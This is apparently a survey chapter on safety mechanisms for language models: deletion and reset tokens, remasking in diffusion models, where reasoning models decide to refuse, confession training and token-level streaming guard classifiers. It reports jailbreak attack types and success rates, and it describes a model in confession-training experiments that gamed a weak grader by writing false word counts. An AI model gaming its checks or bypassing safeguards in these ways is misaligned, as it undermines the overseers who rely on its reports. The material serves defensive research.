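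BSAFE had two weaknesses that the same group addressed a year later. Repeating the faulty passage takes time, and the training examples were of low quality. On ordinary chat requests, another model preferred the BSAFE model's answers to a standard model's only 28.2% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) replaced the repetition with a two-token command. The first token gives the kind of violation, and the second gives the number of tokens to delete. Suppose the model has written 60 good tokens and then a harmful passage of 30. A reset discards all 90 tokens, and BSAFE writes the 30 harmful ones a second time, but the new command deletes those 30 using only two tokens. In practice, it used about 73 fewer tokens per correction than BSAFE.

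To make the new training examples, a program inserts harmful passages into good answers that the model itself wrote. The right place to return to and the right continuation are therefore known in advance. A model trained on these examples won 49.4% of comparisons with a standard model.

This command suits streaming better than a full reset does. A program holds recent tokens in a small buffer and deletes the stated number before the user sees them. Since the model issues the command after writing the passage, the buffer has to be at least as long as the longest passage the model might delete. With a 40-token buffer and a 60-token passage, the user would see about 20 tokens before they disappeared.

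After supervised training, the model trains on its own replies. Another language model, the critic, checks each reply for violations and assigns one reward to the whole reply.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe reply and deletes nothing | +1 |
| Deletes a harmful passage and continues well | +1 |
| Deletes a harmful passage but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes a harmless passage | −0.5 |
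| Leaves a harmful passage in the reply | −1 |

Let p be the probability that a passage is harmful, and suppose that the rest of the reply is safe and corrections always succeed. With these rewards, deleting the passage earns p − 0.5(1 − p) on average, and leaving it earns (1 − p) − p. Deleting is therefore the better choice when p is above 3/7, or about 43%, which includes cases where the passage is slightly more likely to be safe than harmful.

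Sel and colleagues tested the result on harmful requests from LMSYS, a collection of chatbot conversations, and on a version with harmful material placed in the middle of the text. The figures are attack success rates for LLaMA 3 8B.

| Training | Harmful material in the middle | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction training | 81% | 27% |
| Reinforcement learning without deletion | 61% | 25% |
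| Supervised training with deletion | 5% | 16% |
| Supervised training and reinforcement learning with deletion | 3% | 1% |

Supervised examples were enough to teach the model to handle harmful material in the middle of a reply, which is what the examples contained. On ordinary harmful requests, where the model made its own mistakes, most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Even when the critic used in that training was right 82% of the time instead of about 98%, harmful requests succeeded only 2% to 4% of the time across the models. Scores on exam questions and maths hardly changed, but they are weak evidence of whether the model makes needless deletions in answers about medicine or chemistry.

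In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train reasoning models to recover from their own mistakes. They argue that fixed harmful openings cover only a small part of what can go wrong, and that a model's typical mistakes change as training proceeds. A streaming guard model watches the reasoning and marks the point where it turns unsafe. The program stores the request with the reasoning up to that point, and later makes the model continue from there, with a reward if the final answer is safe. It regularly drops the oldest stored cases so that the model practises on current mistakes. Because the recovery happens in the reasoning, a product that hides this text can stream the final answer without taking anything back.

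### Rewriting earlier words in diffusion models

Diffusion language models can change earlier text without any special command. They start from a row of placeholders, called masks, and fill in some of them each round, in any order. A program can put masks back over words the model has already chosen, which is called remasking, and the model then fills those positions again using the surrounding text. If no program intervenes, harmful words tend to stay. In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) found that in successful attacks on the diffusion model LLaDA, 80% of the tokens with a strong harm signal still had a strong signal 32 rounds later.

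One defence leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Once the model has filled the first 32 positions, a small classifier reads its hidden states. If the classifier detects harm, the program masks those positions and 80% of the request, then steers the hidden states towards a refusal while the model fills the gaps. On LLaDA-8B, the average attack success rate fell from 41.4% to 22.7% on one set of requests. For attacks that supply a harmful text with blanks to fill in, it fell only from 85.5% to 63.4%, and on a second model, Dream-7B, the average barely changed. In a test on Dream-7B, attacks succeeded 59.3% of the time when the classifier ran a quarter of the way through and 76% when it ran at the end, even though it had more text to judge by then. The ability to rewrite any part of a reply is of limited use if the remaining text keeps leading the model to the same answer.

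Training seems to work better than remasking alone. In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) masked random positions in harmful replies and trained models to fill each one with the token that normally ends a text. This is the diffusion counterpart of training a model to say "sorry" at any position. The success rate of attacks with blanks to fill in fell from 82.9% to 1.3% on LLaDA and from 84.4% to zero on Dream, although the tests differed from those of Lee and colleagues. Jeung and colleagues also found that LLaDA's original safety training had mainly affected the first positions the model filled, whether it worked from left to right or in random order. The weakness that Qi and colleagues described thus seems to depend on which words the model writes first, wherever they appear in the reply.

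### Whether the training teaches harmful openings

Most of these methods show the model replies with harmful openings during training. This could teach the model to write such openings itself and then correct them.

The loss functions largely keep the model from learning to write the harmful openings in its training data. In Decoupled Refusal Training and in the supervised stage of backtracking, the model reads the harmful opening, but only the tokens after it count towards the loss. Training therefore makes a refusal more likely after a harmful opening without making the opening itself more likely. BSAFE is a partial exception, because the model has to learn to copy the faulty passage between two special tokens.

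Preference training looks more dangerous, since the preferred reply itself may begin harmfully. This is true of ten of the 15 pairs that Xu and colleagues made for each request. But DPO depends only on the difference between the two replies' log-probabilities, each measured against the model before training. The log-probability of a reply is a sum over its tokens. If both replies begin with the same harmful text u, and continue with a in one case and b in the other, the difference is

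[log P(u) + log P(a | u)] − [log P(u) + log P(b | u)] = log P(a | u) − log P(b | u).

The shared opening cancels out for both the model being trained and the original model. In those ten pairs, both replies contain the same harmful text until the better one corrects itself, so training doesn't reward that text. In the other five pairs, the fully safe reply is preferred, which makes harmful openings less likely. The pairs that encourage resets work the same way as the ten.

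Training on later tokens could still change the opening indirectly, because the same parameters produce both, so measurements matter more than the algebra. Yuan and colleagues found that their model almost never gave harmful steps before it apologised. When Zhang and colleagues made the reset token much less probable, their backtracking Llama's rate of unsafe replies about doubled, to roughly 3%, but stayed below the 5.2% of the model that had never learned to reset.

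Sel and colleagues ran the most direct test by blocking the deletion tokens in a model trained with reinforcement learning. Its attack success rate on harmful requests rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% for the model before this training. The training had therefore removed few harmful openings, and most of the safety came from deleting harmful text after the model had written it. The rewards may explain this, since a safe reply and a successful correction both earn +1, and the model has a reason to avoid harmful text only because its corrections sometimes fail. If corrections succeed nine times in ten, a harmful passage followed by a deletion earns 0.88 on average, only slightly less than a reply that was safe from the start.

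Rewarding corrected replies slightly less than replies that needed no correction would train the model more strongly to avoid writing the harmful passage. Without that, the protection depends on the deletion tokens and on a program that acts on them. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can block the tokens or read the text before the program deletes it.

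## Moving the refusal ahead of the visible answer

A reasoning model writes working text, called a chain of thought, before it starts its answer, and many products hide this text from the user. When it is hidden, the model can draft part of a harmful answer, notice the problem and refuse, and the user sees only the refusal. Suppose the reasoning is 300 tokens long and the model recognises the harm at token 250. The answer hasn't begun at that point, whereas in an ordinary streamed reply the user would already have read 250 tokens. At 50 tokens a second, the reasoning delays the answer by 6 seconds, though the model usually spends most of that time working on the question itself.

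The model is still checking its own output, because it uses text it has written, but the refusal comes at the start of the visible answer, where safety training normally puts it. This works only if the product hides the draft and the model can still switch to refusing late in its reasoning.

### How early the reasoning fixes the outcome

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025, revised 2026) tested four open models. Three of them, Qwen3-8B and two DeepSeek models built on Llama 8B and Qwen 7B, learned to reason by imitating the output of a larger model (distillation). The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, learned through reinforcement learning, and its training also taught it to reason about safety rules.

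The test used 1,946 requests, some clearly harmful and some borderline. For each one, the model wrote five separate chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. A scoring program rated every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full and specific help. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the spread of scores across all 25 answers with the spread among answers that shared a chain. For example, if every answer from one chain scores 0 and every answer from another scores 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 across both chains but 0 within each.

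Fixing the chain reduced the spread in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B the average standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003. Since the request stayed the same, the words the model happened to generate while reasoning must have made the difference. The test is less informative about requests that a model refused all 25 times. The model may have been certain to refuse from the start, or it may have reached the same conclusion in every chain.

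Yamaguchi and colleagues cut the chain after each sentence and had the model write the rest ten times, to find where the outcome became fixed. They did this for the Llama-based DeepSeek model and GPT-OSS-20B, using 32 requests for which the outcome depended strongly on the chain. The ten versions often agreed after a single sentence in the DeepSeek model, but agreed more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B.

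Slight differences in the wording of the opening sentence could determine the outcome. For a request about identity theft, the DeepSeek model's average score over 15 attempts was 0.00 when the opening described somebody asking it for instructions. When the opening treated the question as a puzzle for the model itself, the average was 0.98. The same two sentences produced scores of 0.13 and 1.00 in the Qwen-based DeepSeek model, possibly because both models had been trained to imitate the same teacher model. But the pattern did not always hold, since another puzzle-type opening scored only 0.18 in the first model and 0.58 in the second.

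A long chain of thought therefore may not serve as a late check. On these requests, much of the DeepSeek model's reasoning came after the point where it could have changed the result. GPT-OSS-20B had more opportunity to reconsider, but it is also larger and had explicit safety training, so the experiment can't show that distillation caused the difference.

The refusal also seems to depend partly on the reasoning. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered the hidden states of the Llama-based DeepSeek model away from refusal. This reversed 39% of refusals with the chain of thought unchanged, and 70% with it removed. When the model wrote a new chain of thought under steering, 94% of refusals were reversed, and 48% of this effect remained with the new text after the steering stopped.

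### A harm signal that drops at the end

A model may detect harm throughout its reasoning and still answer. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusals and applied it to every token of the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the probe's refusal score rose, levelled off at a high value and then fell sharply over the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning. Better aligned models, including Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

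Yin and colleagues interpret the high score as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. This is hard to reconcile with the resampling results, because one of the models that show this drop is the Llama-based DeepSeek model whose first sentence often determined the outcome. Another possible explanation is that the probe learned to detect a harmful subject as much as a coming refusal, because its examples of refusals came from harmful requests and its other examples came from ordinary chats.

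However, Yin and colleagues found that some attention heads, which bring information forward from earlier tokens, lowered the refusal score at the end of the reasoning. Switching off 3% of the heads cut the attack success rate to below 10%. As a more practical remedy, they fine-tuned the models on the 700 of 40,000 examples with the largest drops in refusal score. On one set of harmful requests, this reduced the attack success rate for the Llama-based model from 32.0% to 5.0%, compared with 2.5% after training on all 40,000.

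*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) found a similar gap in a small test of unsafe medical requests, using a method that puts a model's internal signals into words. A safety concern appeared in 11 of the 14 requests that the model refused while it was still reading them. Refusal language appeared in only 5 at that stage, but in all 14 once the model was writing. In six other cases, the same concerns appeared but no refusal followed, and the model complied.

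### When thinking makes a model easier to attack

*The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026) compared models with and without thinking. It covered nine models, two sets of harmful requests and four kinds of attack. A reply counted as harmful only if all three judge models agreed. The Qwen3 models give the fairest comparison because users can switch their thinking on and off. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen3-8B on AdvBench. The last column shows the effect of Yang's remedy, a safety sentence at the start of the reasoning.

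| Attack | Thinking off | Thinking on | Thinking on, with safety sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-optimised text | 0.8% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Example of a harmful answer | 0.2% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Prompts found by automated search | 22.9% | 40.2% | 0.0% |
| Text that imitates the model's own output | 0.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Thinking raised the attacks' success rate in most other comparisons too, but not all. Against Qwen3-1.7B, the attack that supplies a harmful example succeeded 55.2% of the time with thinking on and 75.6% with it off. The largest increases came from the distilled DeepSeek models, whose thinking can't be switched off. Yang compared them with ordinary chat models of similar size, so those increases may reflect lost safety training more than thinking.

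The judging may also have exaggerated the risk. The sample harmful answer in the judges' instructions included the chain of thought. If the judges also read the reasoning in the test replies, they may have counted some replies as harmful because of text that a product would hide. To compare what users see, the judges would have to read only the final answers.

Harmful answers tended to follow longer reasoning, but the length may not have caused the harm, since a model that refuses has less to plan. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) offers a more specific explanation. With thinking off, the text still contains an empty space where the reasoning would go, and some attention heads that support refusal respond strongly to it. Switching off these heads reduced refusals more than switching off random ones. Filling the space with reasoning may therefore remove a cue that the model learned to associate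 with refusing.

Yang's remedy uses the sensitivity to openings that Yamaguchi and colleagues found. A program starts the chain of thought with a sentence saying that the model will check whether the request is safe and refuse if it isn't. The model continues as if it had written the sentence itself, much as it would continue a prefill. Explicit safety checks then appeared in 69% of Qwen3's chains, up from none. Results were mixed in the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B. On AdvBench, the sentence cut the success rate of computer-optimised text from 90.2% to 11.5%, but the search-based attack still succeeded 97% of the time. On the other set of requests, the search-based attack's success rate fell from 97.1% to 33.3%. Yang tested the remedy only on harmful requests, so its effect on over-refusal is unknown.

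### Decoding a request and arguing for an answer

A reasoning model can write out an encoded request in plain words before answering, which does in one turn what the decode-first procedure did in two. If it decodes the request correctly while the outcome is still open, it has a good chance of refusing in time. GPT-OSS-20B's gradual pattern would allow this, but a model whose first sentence fixes the outcome may be committed before it has decoded anything. This is an inference from plainly worded requests, because Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't test encoded ones.

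Extra reasoning is less useful when the model has already identified the request as harmful. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe reasoning models that identify harmful intent but override that judgement in later steps. Sometimes the model gives the harmful information with a warning. About a third of the harmful replies in Yang's experiments mentioned educational purposes. About 80% contained wording from a list of refusal phrases, which Yang takes as a sign that the models had identified the questions as harmful. But the list includes common expressions such as "never" and "is not", so the true share is probably lower.

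Some of these arguments may come after the decision they appear to support. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied models deciding whether to call an external tool. A probe could sometimes predict the choice before the model had written any reasoning. Steering the hidden states changed the choice in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test, and the reasoning often justified the new choice. Refusal can't always work this way, since different chains of thought led to different outcomes for the same request. But even when a model argues persuasively for answering, the argument may not be what changed its decision.

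Better general reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem. *REFLECTOR* (2026) tested several reasoning models based on Llama 8B. Some were good at school maths, but their safety scores fell sharply when another model had reworded the harmful requests or made them persuasive.

### Training the model to reflect

Developers can instead train the model to examine its reasoning for harm. In *Self-Reflection Improves Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Huang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) added a special token to the vocabulary. After producing this token, the model reflects on what it has written and tries to recover from any harmful text. They built this into the usual post-training. The rate of harmful replies fell from 13.8% to 4.1%, and the models also became more helpful.

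The token resembles the reset token used to discard a reply, but if it appears in the hidden reasoning, no visible text has to be withdrawn. Huang and colleagues also tested several attacks, including one designed against the reflection mechanism. Reflection made the models significantly safer under these attacks, although the training hadn't targeted them. That is encouraging, because an attacker who knows about such a token can try to stop the model from producing it or influence what it writes next.

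*REFLECTOR* trains a model to reflect at each step of its answer. The model first learns the pattern from supervised examples, then is trained on its own attempts with reinforcement learning. The supervised stage made replies longer, but reinforcement learning removed much of the extra length.

Reviewing an answer can make it safe even when the first draft usually isn't. *Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) trained models that read both images and text to write an answer, assess it against a safety policy and revise it. Under one attack, fewer than 40% of the answers were safe before this reflection and more than 90% were safe afterwards. The models hadn't learned to avoid writing harmful drafts. That may be good enough if the user sees only the revision, but a safe response to any disguised request still depends on the review.

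### Rewarding an honest confession

Confession training instead puts the check after the answer. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI asks a model for a report once it has answered. The report covers what the answer should have achieved, whether it did so, and any doubts or safety issues. The reward for the report depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on the task can therefore keep the reward it gained by cheating and earn another for admitting it.

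Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is the easiest way to earn this second reward. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the program that grades it, cheating is more likely to earn the reward for the task. A dishonest confession might also fool its judge half the time, but an honest one is more likely to be rewarded if the judge accepts it more than half the time. This should often happen, because the model can point to exactly where it cheated and the judge has only one claim to check.

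In one experiment, the model had to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put the required word count after each sentence, whatever its real length. During training, the task judge became worse at detecting these failures, while the confessions became nearly 100% accurate, even though the same weak model judged them.

The model thus learned to report the cheating but not to stop. The confession reward gave it no incentive to stop, and Barak and colleagues describe confessions as a way to report misbehaviour, not to prevent it. Models were also more likely to give a false confession when they had failed through confusion than when they had cheated deliberately. This seriously limits the use of confessions for disguised requests, since a model cannot report harm it never recognised.

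### From confession to avoidance

A further proposal would use confession as the first of five stages of training, each of which moves recognition to an earlier point:

1. The model finishes its answer and then reports any fault in a separate turn.
2. It corrects the fault before ending its turn.
3. It interrupts itself while the fault is in progress.
4. It hesitates just before the fault would have begun.
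5. It avoids the fault without any visible hesitation.

Models from earlier stages would help label the examples for later stages. For instance, if a confession identifies a fault in an answer, a program can insert an interruption near the fault and add a corrected continuation. Every accurate interruption would earn a reward, and earlier ones would earn slightly more, to train the model to shorten its recognition delay.

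The plan has no results yet. Its first experiment would use false statements about a made-up database, because a program can mark exactly where each false claim begins. Besides measuring the recognition delay, researchers would train probes on finished answers and apply them to partial ones. If the model interrupts itself earlier but the probes don't detect the fault earlier, the model has probably learned when interruptions tend to occur.

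Everything after the first stage depends on the assumption that what a model learns by judging finished answers also helps it while writing. *Think-Reflect-Revise* cites earlier work that found a similar effect, where training on examples of reflection mainly improved the first attempt. But most of its own models' first answers under attack were still unsafe. The deletion training by Sel and colleagues also suggests limited carry-over, since most of its benefit disappeared when they blocked the deletion command.

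Carry-over also requires the model to use the same parameters for its answers and its self-reports. *Split Personality Training* (2026) deliberately prevents carry-over by putting the reporting skill in a small add-on that is inactive while the model writes its main answer. Developers can then train the add-on to flag possible faults as readily as they like without making the model less useful, but this training can't teach the model to avoid those faults.

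The signal may not exist at the earlier point, either. *Why2Speak* (2026) used probes to try to read a model's decision from its hidden states at four points in its reasoning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters, about the same as a method that used only the text, and 0.976 at the end. The decision had nothing to do with harmful requests, but the result shows that a clear signal at the end can appear without a weaker version earlier for training to strengthen.

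Training a model to refuse before it starts a visible answer is more promising for plainly worded harmful requests, because models often detect the harm while reading them. When a request is disguised, the evidence of harm may appear only once the model decodes the request or drafts an answer. In that case, training can't make the model recognize the harm any earlier, so it would still need a hidden draft or an outside check on the visible one.

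## Classifiers that read the reply token by token

Unlike the probes in *Any-Depth Alignment*, a guard model receives only the request and the text written so far. Running a guard at every token is worthwhile only if the reply contains evidence that the request lacks and the guard uses that evidence. Some guards base their judgments mainly on the request.

### What the reply adds to the request

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) sent about 6,000 requests to seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The source of each request had already labelled it malicious or benign. Another language model then judged whether each of the 41,944 replies complied with a malicious intent. The request and reply labels agreed in only 50.46% of cases. About 53% of the requests were labelled malicious, but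 only 3.66% of the replies were judged harmful.

Whether a request drew a harmful reply depended heavily on the model. Of the 509 requests that drew a harmful reply from at least one of the seven models, only 18 did so from all seven, and 159 did so from just one. A check that reads only the request gives the same result whichever model answers, so it can't separate the harmful replies to a request from the harmless ones.

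The 50.46% figure exaggerates the difference between requests and replies, because "malicious" has two meanings in these data. In AdvBench, it means a request for something harmful. In the other two collections with malicious requests, it means prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's earlier instructions. A model that obeys an injection can still write a harmless reply, such as a poem. The injection collections supplied 2,658 of the 3,178 malicious labels, or 84%.

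*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) avoids this problem by using one scale for requests and replies, from 0 (safe) to 3 (high severity). Annotators at Microsoft rated 1,250 requests and the replies that GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 gave with content filters switched off. The reply was less severe than the request in 61% of pairs, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3% (40 pairs). In 32 of those 40, the request was completely safe.

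A product that reviewed replies only when the request was harmful would have missed those 32 of the 141 harmful replies, although 29 of the 32 were at the lowest harmful level. Only 12.8% of the replies it reviewed would have been harmful. The annotators wrote the requests to cover every level of severity, so these shares don't describe ordinary traffic.

Replies are also harder to judge than requests. When Hu and colleagues used GPT-5 as the grader, its F1 score was 0.87 on requests and 0.31 on replies. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are really harmful, with recall, the share of harmful texts that the grader flags. A perfect grader scores 1. Harmful replies were rare, which lowers precision for any given rate of false alarms. Nearly half of the errors involved educational or explanatory text.

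### How much of the reply a guard needs

To measure what the reply contributes, Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned five guards on requests with finished replies, then tested them with and without the reply. Their main score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. Guessing would score about 0.04 on this test, and a perfect guard would score 1. The last column of the table shows how much of its full score each guard reached without reading the reply.

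| Guard | Request only | Request and finished reply | Share reached without the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 6% |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 72% |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 55% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 65% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 71% |

Every guard did better when given the reply, and the best one depended on it almost completely. A guard trained on requests alone might have done better in the first column, but the experiment didn't include one.

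With the first 30% of the reply, the guards reached roughly 85% to 95% of their full scores. Four of them already had more than half of their score from the request, so the reply added less than those percentages suggest. Llama Guard gives clearer evidence, since its score rose from about 0.05 to 0.78.

One likely reason for the early signal is that models usually refuse or comply in their first few words. A guard can therefore do well on this test by recognising refusals, so a good score is weak evidence that it would catch a reply that begins acceptably and turns harmful later. A running check also can't determine when 30% of the reply is complete, because the final length isn't known yet. Mishra and colleagues tested fixed portions of finished replies and did not run a monitor that stops replies in progress, so they have no figures for how many acceptable replies such a monitor would cut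 off or how much harmful text would appear before it stopped a reply.

### Training on unfinished text

A guard trained on finished replies can do badly on partial ones. Li and colleagues demonstrated this in *From Judgment to Interference* with a guard built on Qwen2.5-7B. Its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for harmful and harmless replies, was 92.8% on finished replies but 78.6% when it judged the text after every token. It still caught 98% of the harmful replies, but let only 63% of the harmless ones through. Judging after every token can give a guard hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm on a single reply.

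Their alternative, the Streaming Content Monitor, learns from labels on individual tokens. Li and colleagues built these labels for 29,000 pairs of requests and replies, as follows:

1. A language model labels each sentence of the reply as harmful or benign.
2. A program keeps only replies whose sentence labels are consistent with the label for the whole reply.
3. In each harmful sentence, the program marks the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and treats other words, such as prepositions, as benign.
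4. Each token takes the label of the word it belongs to.

This method is crude because an ordinary noun in a harmful sentence gets the same label as the name of a weapon. Li and colleagues also tried asking a strong model to pick out the harmful words, and comparing the probabilities that a safety-trained model and an uncensored one gave to each word. They checked the results by hand and found that neither method produced reasonable labels.

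During training, the monitor has two scorers. One gives each token a harm score. The other uses the hidden state at the last token to score the reply as a whole, so that training on partial text also draws on how the reply ended. The joint loss is

L = α · L_tok + (1 − α) · L_hol + β · L_logic,

where L_tok penalises wrong scores for tokens, L_hol penalises wrong scores for whole replies, and α and β set the balance. The last term keeps the two scorers consistent:

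L_logic = −log(1 − c_hol + c_hol · c_max).

Here c_hol is the score for the whole reply and c_max is the highest token score in it. If the whole reply scores 0.9 and the highest token score is 0.2, the expression in brackets is 0.28 and the loss is 1.27. If the highest token score is 0.95 instead, the loss is only about 0.05. The term thus trains the monitor to give at least one token a high score in any reply it scores as harmful. When c_hol is close to 0, the loss is close to 0 whatever the token scores are, so preventing false alarms in harmless replies depends mostly on L_tok. As expected, removing the logic term from the 7-billion-parameter version lowered its recall on harmful replies from 97.2% to 92.4%.

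In use, the monitor keeps only the token scorer. It stops the reply once it has counted k harmful tokens, even if they aren't next to each other. As k increased in the experiments, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. A product for children might use a small k and accept more false alarms, while a customer service product might use a larger one.

The monitor read an average of 18% of each reply and reached a macro F1 above 95% at all three model sizes. Harmful replies in the dataset average about 416 words, so 18% of a typical one is about 75 words. The monitor stopped more than 80% of the harmful replies within the first 30% of their tokens.

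These percentages are measured from the beginning of the reply, not from the onset of harm, so they don't show recognition delay. A stop after 75 words is late if the harm began in the first sentence, but early if it would have begun in the fifth. The test replies also came from the same dataset as the training replies. When Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter monitor on three public collections of replies in *NExT-Guard*, its F1 for harmful replies averaged 74.5%, compared with 97.2% on its own dataset.

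### Finding the first unsafe token

Labels based on parts of speech mark words in harmful sentences, but to stop a reply at the right moment, a guard needs to learn where the reply becomes unsafe. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open guards with up to 8 billion parameters. Its two versions are Qwen3Guard-Gen, which judges complete texts, and Qwen3Guard-Stream, which scores each token as it arrives. Both can label text as safe, controversial or unsafe, and an operator can choose to treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

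To train the streaming version, the developers had to find the first unsafe token in each unsafe reply. According to Lenin and colleagues' summary, a program cuts the reply after every token, and a model generates several continuations from each cut. Qwen3Guard-Gen then classifies the continuations. The earliest cut with mostly unsafe continuations becomes the proposed boundary, which a language model acting as judge has to confirm. Tokens before the boundary count as safe in training, and those from the boundary onwards count as unsafe or controversial.

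The judge is important because continuations depend on the request as well as the text so far. After a harmful request, a compliant model may turn almost any opening into a harmful answer, so without the judge's confirmation, the boundary could fall on a harmless first word.

Classifiers are somewhat less accurate when they judge partial text. Across six public sets of replies, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream averages an F1 of 80.4% in strict mode, compared with 83.6% for the version that reads the finished reply.

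StreamGuard, the forecasting guard that Kavumba and colleagues built, does not need an exact boundary. For each partial reply, four language models write four continuations each, and a judge scores each one from 0 to 1. The guard learns to predict the average score. If 12 continuations score 1 and four score 0, the target is 0.75. Anthropic's streaming classifiers also learn to anticipate harm, but from the verdict on the one reply that was actually written.

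Kavumba and colleagues compared the 8-billion-parameter versions of StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream on 813 unsafe replies. StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of them by the end of the marked sentence and 2.5% later, and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 89.9% by that point and 2.2% later, and missed 7.9%.

This is a weak test of timing. In 91% of the replies, the marked sentence was the first one, so the guard had little chance to fire too early. Because every reply was unsafe, a guard could also score perfectly by firing at the first token every time. Kavumba and colleagues checked for indiscriminate alarms with harmless replies from an XSTest collection, where both guards had a false-alarm rate of about 4.5%. But most requests in XSTest are harmless too, so a guard that recognised harmful requests and ignored the replies could do well on both tests.

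Other systems avoid labelling tokens by hand. *SentGuard* uses labels for whole sentences, on the grounds that single tokens are fragments and lead to unstable decisions. It catches 90.5% of unsafe cases within two sentences, with a false-alarm rate of 7.41%. *ADTGuard*'s training starts with labels for whole replies, which don't show when harm begins, and gradually refines them into training targets for individual tokens.

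### Early alarms that come from the request

A guard that flags a reply before the harmful content begins may have correctly predicted where the text was going. It may also have reacted to a sensitive word or to the request alone. In a test with only harmful replies, all of these look like early detection.

Fang and colleagues compared the alarms of two guards, the Streaming Content Monitor and Qwen3Guard-Stream, with the judgement of annotators who marked the first harmful token in 300 replies. The replies were chosen because the harmful part was easy to locate. Both guards tended to raise alarms before the marked token, with many more alarms near the beginning of the reply. Fang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a guard learns to react to individual words instead of their meaning in context. They give examples of Qwen3Guard-Stream doing this, but the timing alone can't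 show whether a word or the request set off an alarm.

NExT-Guard doesn't need labels for individual tokens. It takes a guard designed for finished texts and passes the guard's hidden states through a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates them into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A program finds the features, typically 32, whose activity differs most between safe and unsafe examples. At each new token, NExT-Guard adds up the activity of these features, giving more weight to those that separate the examples better, and stops the reply if the total passes a threshold.

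The distribution of NExT-Guard's alarms was closer to that of the human marks. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because early alarms in some replies and late ones in others could produce the same overall distribution. NExT-Guard also had a higher average F1 across three public collections, 84.3% against 77.0% for the best competing streaming guard, but the lead came from one collection, SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8% against 63.7%. It scored 3.4 points lower than that guard on one of the other collections and 0.2 points higher on the other.

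To separate the effect of the reply from that of the request, Lenin and colleagues prepared 332 requests, each with one reply that turns harmful partway through and one that stays safe. Both replies answer the same request, so a guard can tell them apart only by reading them. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 rarely told them apart.

| Replies on which the first version fired | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
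| Only the harmful reply (correct) | 13.9% |
| Both replies | 45.8% |
| Neither reply | 40.4% |
| Only the safe reply | 0% |

In the harmful replies, the guard's median first alarm came 40 tokens before the harmful content began. But the guard also fired on many of the safe replies, so the early alarms may not reflect skill at forecasting harm.

Lenin and colleagues also point to the empty last row, arguing that a guard that read the replies would sometimes get a pair the wrong way round. This is weaker evidence, since a perfect guard would never do so either. The stronger evidence is that about 86% of pairs received the same verdict for both replies. The other 13.9% were judged correctly, which suggests that the reply had some influence, but usually too little to change the verdict.

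The training data explain much of this. Developers often collect harmful replies from models with little safety training, which start answering at once. Of the 144,721 unsafe replies used to train the first version, 97.8% were harmful from the first token. Very few replies therefore changed from safe to harmful, and the guard could classify most training examples correctly from the request alone. Such a guard works much like a check on the prompt, even though it runs on every token of the reply.

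### Teaching a guard to read the reply

To correct the first version, Lenin and colleagues analysed its errors and produced 106,043 new replies. Every safe reply is paired with an unsafe one that answers the same request with similar vocabulary and length. About half of the unsafe replies begin with safe text, such as a caveat or a refusal, and then turn harmful. The safe and harmful parts were written separately, so the point where the harm begins is known exactly. In most of the earlier data, a judge quoted the first harmful passage and a program searched the text for it.

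The training loss treats tokens before the onset as safe and tokens from the onset onwards as unsafe. In replies that change from safe to harmful, tokens within 16 positions of the onset count three times as much as the others, which gives more weight in training to the point where the guard should fire. They counted five times as much in the original training, where such changes were much rarer.

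Two earlier attempts show why the twins have to match closely:

- Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline replies as safe without adding unsafe versions. False alarms halved, but recall fell by 17 percentage points, because the guard began to treat whole topics as safe.
- They then used pairs in which different models had written the safe and unsafe replies. The share of matched pairs that the guard handled correctly rose from 13.9% to 88%, but F1 on public test sets rose by only 0.16 points. The guard had probably learned to recognise the writing style of each model, at least in part.

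In the final corrective data, the same model writes both twins, and an independent judge checks their labels.

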